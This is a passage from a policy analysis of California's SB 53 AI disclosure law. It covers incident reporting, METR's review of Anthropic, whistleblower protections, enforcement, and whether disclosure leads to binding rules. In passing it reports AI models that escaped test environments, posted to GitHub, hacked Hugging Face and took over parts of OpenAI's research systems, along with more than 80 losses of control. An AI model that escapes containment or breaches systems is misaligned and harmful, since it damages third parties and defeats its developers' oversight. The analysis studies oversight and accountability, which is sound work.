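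But OpenAI had also disclosed a different escape the day before it announced its role in the hack. It said it had paused a model that escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. No known law required any of these announcements, so the companies disclosed voluntarily, though doing so became easier once a competitor had gone first.

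Liability seems to have mattered most later. OpenAI had announced its main safeguards by 26 August, before California's subpoena and lawsuit, so neither could have caused them. But the attorneys general had already threatened action, and OpenAI's lawyers could foresee lawsuits from the day of the discovery. California's legal power helped most clearly in obtaining information. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave investigators an incident count roughly three times the public one.

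OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act, because the agents had taken over parts of its own research systems. A company would want to fix that even if nobody outside heard about it. OpenAI's report attributes the new safeguards partly to this incident and partly to the abilities of Astra, the model it was about to release.

Comparing the hack with the incidents that OpenAI did not publish gives some idea of how much each of these causes matters. The hack, which an outside victim had already announced, became public within a day of OpenAI discovering it. Most of the other incidents apparently had not become public by November. Severity could explain part of this difference, since OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as serious. But the difference also suggests that outside detection causes much of the disclosure that people credit to voluntary openness.

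In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for tracking and publishing cases in which its models act against its intentions, along with six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). This might reduce the gap between what the company knows and what it publishes, but OpenAI still decides what to include. Outsiders would need a complete list of incidents to check its choices.

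### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can check a company's account before anything goes wrong. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR access to internal data about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

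SB 53 lacks this kind of checking. A reader of the August report could not have discovered the problem, because the evidence was inside the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry if faster progress is dangerous. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, just as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

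METR depended on Anthropic for access. A company can decline to invite a reviewer back, which gives the reviewer some reason to be gentle, although METR's criticism of the risk report suggests it was not very gentle here. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence, or a regulator who could read material the public cannot see, would be in a stronger position.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if a company observes or expects such progress. The order of events does not establish that METR forced the admission.

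Anthropic must have seen METR's evidence before publication, since it chose what to redact, and it may have reached its own conclusion weeks earlier. Both organisations were also looking at the same underlying progress, but METR estimated progress that had already happened, while Anthropic said it based its decision on expected models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

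Securities law may have done as much as METR to make Anthropic state its position clearly. Anthropic made the statement in an amended S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, and investors can sue over material errors or omissions in it. Researchers would need Anthropic's internal drafts from before and after METR's review to separate the two influences.

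### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. However, the study includes only frauds that somebody eventually uncovered, and health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

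SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation but pays no reward. Late amendments also narrowed which people and which reports it protects. Contractors lost their protection, according to the Assembly's analysis. San Francisco Public Press reports that the changes excluded most people who work for AI companies and limited protected reports to four types of incident, three of which require that someone has already been injured or killed. The enacted text is somewhat broader, because it also protects covered staff who report a violation of the act itself, but it covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents.

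A researcher who noticed the agents' messages in May might not have had such a job. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects those who report suspected violations of the law. Someone who wanted to report a legal but dangerous test might not have been protected by either law.

Insiders seem to have talked to journalists anyway. The 15 attorneys general quoted a news report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from tests. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to reporters.

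### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

As of early December 2026, California appears to have brought no public case under SB 53. In February and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law, but the attorney general's office had said only that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The November suit shows that the office is willing to take a leading developer to court, but it was brought under older laws.

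The older laws were probably more useful in this case. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while the Unfair Competition Law also allows court orders and the return of money. Prosecutors could perhaps have alleged that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework, but the framework covers internal models only in some cases.

A year without a public case does not prove that companies comply or that the state has given up. Investigations are confidential, and even the urgent Hugging Face case took four months to reach court. But deterrence depends on how likely companies think a fine is, and a developer that sees two detailed complaints lead to no visible result may think a fine is less likely.

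From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblowers' reports alongside the state's summary of incidents. Both summaries will combine anonymised reports, so readers will not be able to tell which company had a problem or compare a company's public statements with its private reports.

An incident summary with few entries would be hard to interpret. Companies may have had few serious incidents, the definition may have excluded incidents that did occur, or someone may have failed to report them. The more than 80 losses of control in the complaint are a useful comparison. If the state's summary lists hardly any, the narrow definition is the most likely reason. A higher number in the second year could reflect companies learning what to report rather than an increase in incidents.

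### A first step or a substitute

Supporters present SB 53 as the start of a longer process. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, he described it as building on a "trust, but verify" approach recommended by the governor's working group (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Without the audits, checking depends on whistleblowers and incident reports, and Transformer called the law more "trust" than "verify".

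The argument for accepting such a law is that the alternative may be no law at all. The governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. A disclosure law gives officials some experience with the industry and, Ziosi and colleagues argue, evidence for later rules. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53's passage.

California's data breach law, a useful precedent, has required companies since 2003 to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. Every other state eventually passed a similar law. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. California added a duty to take reasonable security measures in 2004, so disclosure did not prevent a binding security rule there. Congress, however, has still not passed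 a general data-security law.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the opposite argument, that disclosure appeals to legislators because it seems cheap and lets them avoid harder choices. New York provides some support for this, because it used California's disclosure law, SB 53, as the model when it removed a binding rule, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It is impossible to know whether New York would have kept the ban without SB 53, since the governor might have vetoed the bill.

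OpenAI has moved towards supporting binding rules. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. It would define serious incidents as those that could breach another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but perhaps not an escape that damaged only OpenAI's systems.

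OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, and critics question its motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them, but may also be necessary. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws. These criticisms do not make the proposal wrong, but they suggest that legislators should draft the definitions themselves.

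The proposal came from an accident that SB 53 did not cover, not from companies' reports under the law. Disclosure can lead to better rules only if legislators learn from it about failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Under the current definition, the first state summary could leave out every loss of control described in California's own lawsuit.
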